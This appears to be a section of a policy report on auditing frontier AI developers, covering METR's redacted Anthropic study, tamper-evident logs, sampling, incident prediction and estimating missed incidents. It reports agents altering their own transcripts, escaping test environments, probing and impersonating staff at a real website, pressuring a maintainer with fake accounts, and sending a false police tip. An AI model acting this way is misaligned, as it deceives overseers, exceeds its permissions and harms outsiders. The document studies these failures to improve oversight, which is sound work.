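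AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so every audit of a frontier developer depends partly on the developer's honesty. An auditor can still report which conclusions depend on that honesty, information that a simple verdict of "passed" would leave out.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In its November 2026 study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR saw far more than outsiders usually do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They saw:

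- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models;
- internal measurements from training, and the computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training;
- data on staff numbers and their use of AI, along with employee surveys;
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and could not, so it worked from Anthropic's records of their performance.

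This access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but only someone with the private report could see how close the estimate was to 2.

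Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check much less than METR could. The published benchmark analysis gives a figure of 1.9, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. A sceptical reader could use the public figures to argue that little had changed.

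METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which may be its report's most important finding for policymakers. They cannot check it because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

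Anthropic's wish to avoid speeding up other developers is reasonable, because a published guide to faster AI research could make competition between developers more dangerous. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't judge how well each one serves either purpose without seeing what was removed. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

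### Keeping records that nobody can quietly change

A legal duty to preserve logs would be the simplest protection against missing evidence. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not require the logs to reveal tampering. Storing every action of thousands of agents would be expensive. Some logs would contain users' private conversations, and any of them could become evidence in a lawsuit. Developers might record less to avoid these problems, so the law would have to specify what to record as well as how long to keep it.

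To make later changes detectable, a developer could lodge a digital fingerprint of each record with an outsider:

1. When an agent finishes a task, the developer's system computes a short code from the full log. Changing even one character of the log would change the code.
2. The developer sends the code to an outside witness and keeps the log.
3. An auditor later asks for the log, recomputes the code and compares it with the one the witness holds.

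This method protects trade secrets well because the witness never sees the log. It would catch an employee who rewrote a log after an incident, but not an agent that falsified the log before the system computed the code. Special hardware can prove which program produced a record, but not that the program behaved correctly.

An authentic record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have captured only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the recording stopped exactly at the tool's size limit. A log cut short this way would still match its fingerprint. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what its makers left out.

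The tools that create the logs need checking too, because if an agent can fool a monitor, the monitor's logs can mislead an auditor even if nobody alters them. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat such tools as "security-critical infrastructure" because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* also describe two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the developer's internal systems for monitoring agents. Both found new vulnerabilities.

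Keeping full copies outside the company would protect against deletion, but it would create another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither incident gave the attackers sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses. Storing only fingerprints of routine records outside the company, and full copies only after a serious incident, would limit what a thief could take.

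### Access rights, surprise checks and trade secrets

Well-preserved records are of little use to an auditor if the developer can refuse access. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme gives an auditor the top grade for control only if the auditor's access is enforceable. Illinois will entitle auditors to all reasonably necessary materials, but an auditor can't ask for a document without knowing it exists. A full index of models, tests and incidents would therefore be one of the most useful things a law could require.

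A company that is legally compelled to answer an auditor's questions may have its lawyers answer them as narrowly as possible. Anthropic, by contrast, gave METR more than METR had expected, and Anthropic's researchers explained what the numbers meant. An auditor with a subpoena can get the numbers but is less likely to get a helpful explanation. It may be best for the auditor to have a legal right to the evidence but rarely need to use it, since the developer would know that refusing would only delay disclosure.

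Unannounced sampling would make it harder for a company to prepare a flattering selection. Suppose 2% of a developer's agent runs contain a serious violation. If an auditor picks 100 runs at random, the chance of including at least one violation is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If the developer picks the 100 runs that the auditor reviews, the chance that they include a violation could be zero. Even random sampling is poor at finding rare events. If only one run in 10,000 contains a violation, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one. To find such rare violations reliably, the auditor would have to search all the runs, which in practice means using AI.

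The auditor should use another company's model to review the logs, to avoid sharing the developer's blind spots, but most developers would not accept sending confidential logs to a competitor's servers. The auditor could instead run a downloadable model on the developer's premises, though it may be less capable. People could then reread a random sample of the runs the model passed, and ordinary software could handle any check with a definite answer, such as whether an agent contacted a forbidden address.

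Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize information that is too sensitive to share. This would be risky if the developer's own model wrote the summaries, because the auditor would again depend on evidence the company produced and might never learn what the model left out.

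Someone other than the auditor and the company could read the full version of a redacted report. METR explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it knew what the public was missing. No outsider has publicly done the same for METR's own report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

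A committee of Britain's House of Commons has already asked for the full version. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it or the omitted information, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that even if there was a good reason not to publish the information, it could still be shared confidentially with Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

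Byrne's argument is persuasive, because a committee that kept the report secret would not speed up any other developer. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks. The committee would also need technical advisers to judge whether the withheld evidence supports METR's conclusions. Those advisers should have no ties to METR or to any AI developer, which would rule out many of the people best able to do the work.

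## How far can failures be foreseen and designed out?

Many of the failures described so far happened in other industries first. Oil companies resisted wider reporting rules, car owners favoured lenient inspectors, and factory managers screened the records that auditors saw. If oversight keeps failing in the same ways, people designing AI oversight schemes could list the failures in advance and guard against each one.

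Raji and colleagues took roughly this view in 2022, after surveying American audit systems in fields such as finance, transport and health care. Third-party auditors needed accreditation in every system where companies chose and paid them. Every system also gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay unaccredited auditors, omitting a safeguard that every comparable system in the survey had.

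The opposing view is that companies adapt to whatever is on the list, and that new technology fails in ways nobody thought to include. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that sufficiently complex systems will inevitably have severe accidents over time. They also report that when the federal safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or argued that a defect had nothing to do with safety. One later issued a voluntary recall for the problem it had denied. On this view, the people running a scheme mainly need ways to notice that it is failing.

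The computing thresholds in AI law show how a company might adapt to a rule. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways around such a threshold, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and doing more computing each time someone uses the model. Ansari suggests that with the last method, a developer might need only 10^24 training operations to get a capability that would otherwise take 10^26, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

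But researchers had published that warning too, so the two sides partly disagree about how detailed a prediction has to be. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, points out that OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software tool Artifactory. Nobody could have listed that flaw in advance, but somebody could have listed "an agent gets out of its test environment", which would have been enough to justify an alarm on the network connection.

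### Six failures and who saw them coming

The table scores six failures from the AI record. Most of the warnings come from Raji and colleagues and from Wei and Heim. Another comes from *Managing risks of our own work*, in which an AI evaluation group acknowledged that its research could be dangerous and withheld details of how it got the best performance from AI agents.

| Failure | Did anyone predict it in print? | Where it appeared in AI | Did the design in force guard against it? |
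|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow thresholds | Yes. Wei and Heim (2025) warned that poorly defined thresholds let companies avoid reporting, and stressed near misses | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No. The breach fell below California's threshold |
| Auditors picked by the audited | Yes, for frontier AI. Raji and colleagues (2022) had already seen it in hiring software | Illinois law and White House accord, 2026 | Partly. Illinois bans fees tied to results, but the developer still chooses |
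| Passive enforcement | Yes. Raji and colleagues (2022) warned that complaints are a biased guide and that people rarely know when a company is using an algorithm | New York City's hiring law, from 2023 | No. The city relied on complaints |
| Dependence on access | Yes. Raji and colleagues (2022) described auditors who got access only on the company's terms | Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | No. METR refuses fees but still needs an invitation |
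| Altered records | In part. Raji and colleagues (2022) warned about managers filtering evidence | OpenAI's agents, 2026 | No. Investigators had to work with partly altered transcripts |
| Evaluators causing incidents | In part. *Managing risks of our own work* was mainly about the danger of publishing | Three evaluators' tests, 2026 | No. The tests reached outsiders' systems |

Four of the six failures had clear warnings and the other two had partial ones, yet the design in force did not fully guard against any of them. This supports the first view, but it also means that knowing about a failure was seldom enough to prevent it. California's legislators considered a broader definition of an incident in 2024, in the bill that the governor vetoed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argued eleven months before the Hugging Face breach that reporting on agents had to go beyond existing AI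 incident schemes. The people who would have to pay for a safeguard usually have a say in whether it becomes law.

The score overstates how well the forecasters did, however, because the list contains only things that went wrong. A fair test would also count warnings that have not come true, including two from Wei and Heim that may still prove right. They thought regulators might avoid asking for reports that made them look bad, but the EU's AI Office responded to the 2026 incidents by demanding more information. They also doubted that developers would share what they knew, but several published detailed accounts.

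Some safeguards also create problems that a list of failures leaves out. Wei and Heim caution that a reporting threshold can be so low that the operator is overwhelmed by reports of little value.

Altered records are the most interesting case for the dispute between the two views. According to METR, OpenAI's agents researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had solved their tasks. A factory manager who hides a timesheet has a very different motive, but the old remedy, a record that the inspected party cannot rewrite, would help in both cases. Designers may therefore be able to prevent some new failures without predicting them.

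Evaluators' dependence on developers for access looks harder to design out. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has written an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. He also finds that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. A better disclosure form could cover those, but only a legal right for evaluators to return would fix the access problem. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators who work on behalf of the companies they assess.

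### When the evaluator causes the incident

In October 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave frontier AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group not involved in running the test, for benchmark answers that did not exist. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how the agents probed for hidden parts of the site, tried to inject commands into its database, and impersonated Epoch AI's staff by name and job title.

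Trajectory Labs then redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and twice went back to it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events in all and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

Trajectory Labs was testing the agents' alignment, so it may have made the task impossible on purpose to see how they would react. But after the Hugging Face investigation, an evaluator had good reason to expect agents to attack an impossible test, and to make sure the agents could not reach any real website. Trajectory Labs also disclosed a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave, which is a very ordinary organizational failure.

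No regulator required either organization to publish anything. Neely thinks Trajectory Labs stayed honest because it knew Epoch AI would publish its own account. That is plausible, but this check works only if the victim notices the intrusion, can trace it and knows how to write it up. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, filed Claude's false tip as spam. Epoch AI has proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it while it runs, and report fully afterwards. Consent would have been the most useful here, since Epoch AI could have refused.

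A government evaluator had similar trouble in July, when agents in a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people outside the test. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off, because the institute wanted to see what they could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. AISI planned an outside review by METR, whose donors include the institute.

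Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* covers the contractor whose misconfigured test let several developers' models into real companies' systems. So a company working for developers, a public body and a smaller evaluation firm all caused incidents within a few months. Changing who pays the evaluator would not have prevented these incidents, because the danger came from running capable agents with weak containment. Any operator that tests models should have to report its own accidents to someone else.

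Accidents caused by a safety check were new to AI, but other industries had seen them. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a safety test, so a designer who had asked whether a check could itself cause an accident would have had a well-known example.

### How engineers forecast the failure of a NASA overseer

In *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT tried a more systematic way to foresee failures than working from a list of past ones.

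Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. The accident board recommended a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and NASA created one. Senior engineers called warrant holders would set technical standards and decide whether to grant programmes exemptions, called waivers. Their funding came from outside the programmes they oversaw. Leveson's team examined how the new design might go wrong.

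The team treated safety as a matter of control. Each person in a safety system gives instructions to others and needs feedback to know whether the instructions are working, so an accident can happen even if every machine works and everyone follows the rules. The analysis went roughly as follows:

1. Define the hazard. For NASA it was poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. The team derived requirements from this, for instance that safety decisions must be independent of cost and schedule and must rest on complete, current information.
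2. Draw the control structure. This showed who was responsible for what, from Congress and the White House down to engineers and contractors, and what feedback each of them received.
3. Match every requirement to somebody's responsibilities. A requirement with nobody responsible for it is a gap.
4. Take each responsibility and ask how it could fail. The person might not act, might do the wrong thing, might act too late, or might stop too soon.
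5. Sort the resulting risks into those that need attention now, those that would build up over time, and those that normal procedures can handle.
6. Simulate how the risks would interact over several years, and look for measurements that would give early warning.

The team found about 250 risks in four broad categories. The authority might approve something unsafe, or block something safe and lose support as a result. It might take too long to decide, or decide correctly but have no effect on what NASA built and flew. All four could apply to an AI auditor, although most of the debate about AI audits concerns only the first.

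In some of the simulations, the new authority gained credibility and kept risk low for years, while in others it started well but then lost influence and could not keep up with its work. Even in the successful runs, managers who saw few accidents came to regard safety as a solved problem and moved attention and money elsewhere. A growing backlog of incidents under investigation gave earlier warning than the number of waivers, which rose noticeably only once risk was already climbing.

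These predictions never had a fair test because a new administrator took over NASA in 2005 and the agency replaced the warrant-holder system within about two years, too soon to compare the simulated decline with a real one. The simulation also depended on the team's assumptions about how managers and engineers behave. The study is therefore better evidence that analysts can find gaps on paper than that they can predict which of 250 risks will cause harm.

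Finding the gaps would still be valuable. If someone had applied the third step to California's law, one requirement would surely have been that somebody detect incidents the developer has not noticed. The law gives that job to nobody. The exercise needs no new technology or cooperation from developers, and a legislature could ask for it before voting on a bill.

### Estimating what a scheme misses

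An operator that receives 40 reports in a year cannot tell from them whether there were 40 incidents or 4,000. The developers may not know either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in July that AI companies may lack the monitoring to detect when their own models are causing harm.

A second source of incidents makes an estimate possible. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks. For incidents, the formula is:

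estimated total = (incidents in source A × incidents in source B) ÷ incidents in both

Suppose companies file 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies reported 12 of the researchers' 30 incidents, or 40%. If they report the same share of all incidents, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 65 to 130.

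The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. That is often false, because both sources find conspicuous incidents more easily. In this invented example, the lists have 40 and 30 incidents as before, but the true total is 200:

| | Conspicuous incidents | Obscure incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
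| True number | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Companies file | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Researchers find | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| On both lists, on average | 14.4 | 1.6 | 16 |

The formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 16 = 75, far below the true total of 200. The official channel therefore appears to catch 53% of incidents when it catches only 20%. Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer here, but only because the example says which incidents are conspicuous. The formula can also overestimate the total if researchers deliberately look for incidents that companies have not disclosed, because the overlap will then be too small.

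A 2015 study by Dolbeer, cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, mostly bird strikes, were reaching the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed. Such duplicates are needed to calculate the overlap between sources, though an office trying to save money might see them as waste.

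No AI scheme has a comparable figure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a search of the company's own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. In August, staff compiling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases, but no others as serious.

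If the two scans are treated as independent, they imply a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, of which the first scan caught 75%. But they were not independent, because both relied on AI to search and could have missed the same type of incident if Claude tends to overlook it. Anthropic published these results on September 9, before it discovered that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The wider scan may not have covered the run that produced the tip, or may have rated a false tip as less serious than a break-in. Either way, the company's very large search did not establish how many incidents there had been.

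A list compiled independently of the developers would be a better comparison, and outsiders have begun to make one. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched data from a Portuguese web archive and a website-scanning service. They found traces of failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national library and archives, with no sign that the agents obtained anything private. But the series this work belongs to, Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, includes a case in which neither the model nor the person running it is known. The operator of a reporting system could not tell whether a company had already reported such a case. Requiring developers to include the time and the web address in every report would make matching much easier.

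Adding more incident lists does not help find missed incidents if the lists share a source. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, so the two would overlap almost completely, and comparing them would not show what both had missed.

### Pilots, delays, reviews and planted cases

A pilot can show whether companies will join a scheme, what it costs and whether auditors can do the work. The aviation regulator's first reporting programme was in effect a pilot, and it had clearly failed after six months without a report, but most failures are harder to spot. If one audit in 50 misses something serious, a pilot of 20 audits has a 67% chance of containing no such mistake (0.98^20). Connecticut's pilot of licensed verifiers has the further problem that developers that expect to pass are the most likely to volunteer. Gujarat avoided this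 by choosing the plants in its trial at random.

Delaying a law's start gives people time to write standards and train auditors. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first compulsory audits. But nobody will learn from the delay how developers will behave under the law unless someone runs trial audits, and companies can use the same months to lobby for changes. The law may also be out of date by the time it takes effect. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring auditors, by contrast, leaves little time for standards or training.

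A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law after it takes effect. The one in California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year from 2027, but it does not mention the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in 2026. A review can also go wrong by relying on the scheme's own figures. The law could instead require an estimate from overlapping sources, and could order a review whenever a serious incident that nobody had been obliged to report became public. The Hugging Face breach would then have triggered a review in July 2026, before the first annual one.

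Planted cases have an advantage over the other tools because the tester knows the right answer. If a state auditor sends an emergency office 20 realistic test reports and 14 reach someone competent to read them, the office's measured success rate is 70%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. New York's Comptroller tested the city's hotline in a similar way. An overseer could also hide known faults in a system before an audit and count how many the auditor finds.

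Such tests cover only the faults that the people planting them can imagine, so they are weakest against the new kinds of failure that worry the second camp. They also cannot measure whether a company would report a real embarrassment, since disclosing a fake one would not hurt the company. The test also has to be convincing: a tired official may not notice that a report is fictitious, but Trajectory Labs' agents recognized a copied website and looked for the real one.
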